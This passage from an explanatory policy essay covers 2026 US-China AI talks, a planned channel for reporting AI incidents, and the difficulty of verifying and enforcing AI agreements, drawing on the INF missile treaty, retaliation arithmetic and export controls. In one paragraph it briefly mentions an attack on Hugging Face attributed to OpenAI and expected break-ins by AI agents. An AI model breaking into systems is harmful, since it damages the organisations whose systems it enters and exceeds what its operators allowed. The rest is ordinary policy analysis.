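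In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments. The governments use different names for the talks, "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", but otherwise describe much the same agreement. The White House expected the next exchange by November, and China expected it in November. Neither statement mentions a limit on AI development or a way to verify one.

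The White House set no date for opening the US-China channel for AI incidents, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). It was also unclear which incidents would justify using it and what information the countries would share. A government could therefore stay silent about a serious incident without clearly breaking the agreement.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to require companies to report serious incidents at home. The US federal government has no such general requirement, and California's law did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, although Triolo expects the channel to handle break-ins by AI agents.

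Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States had established the AI dialogue with China, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced the results of a November meeting. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that current relations allowed. But he still valued the talks because they could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

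### Inspection, retaliation and export controls

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a useful precedent because it allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to inspect each other's military sites. It banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries exchanged lists of missiles, sent inspectors to count them and watched each other destroy them. By 1991 they had eliminated 2,692 missiles.

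The inspectors also had to protect legitimate secrets. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk still made a permitted missile that partly resembled a banned one. American inspectors stayed permanently outside the factory and could X-ray departing containers to check for the banned missile, without seeing how the factory worked or studying the permitted missile in detail. An inspector who checks the cables between AI chips without reading the code would be doing something similar.

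Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, based on its own intelligence. Russia denied it, and no court could settle the dispute or punish Russia. The United States left the treaty in 2019. Inspections had let each country check that the other was keeping its promise, but the main way either could enforce that promise was to stop keeping its own.

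Such retaliation can deter a breach if the other side discovers it soon enough. Suppose a state gains 5 units of advantage for each month it secretly breaks an AI agreement. When the other side finds out, the agreement collapses and the state loses two years of cooperation worth 1 unit a month, or 24 units in total. It would lose overall if caught after three months, with 15 units gained, but would come out ahead if caught after five, with 25. The 90-day run in the example could be finished before inspectors had enough evidence. If the resulting model gave its owner a lasting military advantage, ending the agreement afterwards would be a poor remedy.

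Missiles are also easier to control than AI. Inspectors can count both missiles and chips, but a destroyed missile is gone, while someone can copy a trained model in minutes. A missile's purpose is obvious, whereas the same chips can run a hospital's software one day and train a forbidden model the next.

Export controls do not require the other side's consent. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it could relax them if China kept an agreement or tighten them if it did not. Scher and Thiergart add that controls can concentrate chips in fewer countries, which makes monitoring easier. If the controls and cybersecurity were strong enough to keep frontier development in the United States, the US government might not need an international agreement for a while, because it could regulate its own companies.

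But this threat works only while China needs American chips. Controls also give China a reason to smuggle chips and develop its own, which would make chips harder to track. McGuire thinks that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If so, China may see an agreement to freeze current positions as a way to keep it behind.

China also has leverage, because it could withhold rare earths and other critical minerals in response. InfoCom reports that the two countries are still working on American concerns about shortages of these materials. Each side can therefore punish the other economically without a court, but either could also use the threat to win an unrelated trade dispute. A state that expects restrictions whether or not it keeps its promise has little reason to keep it.
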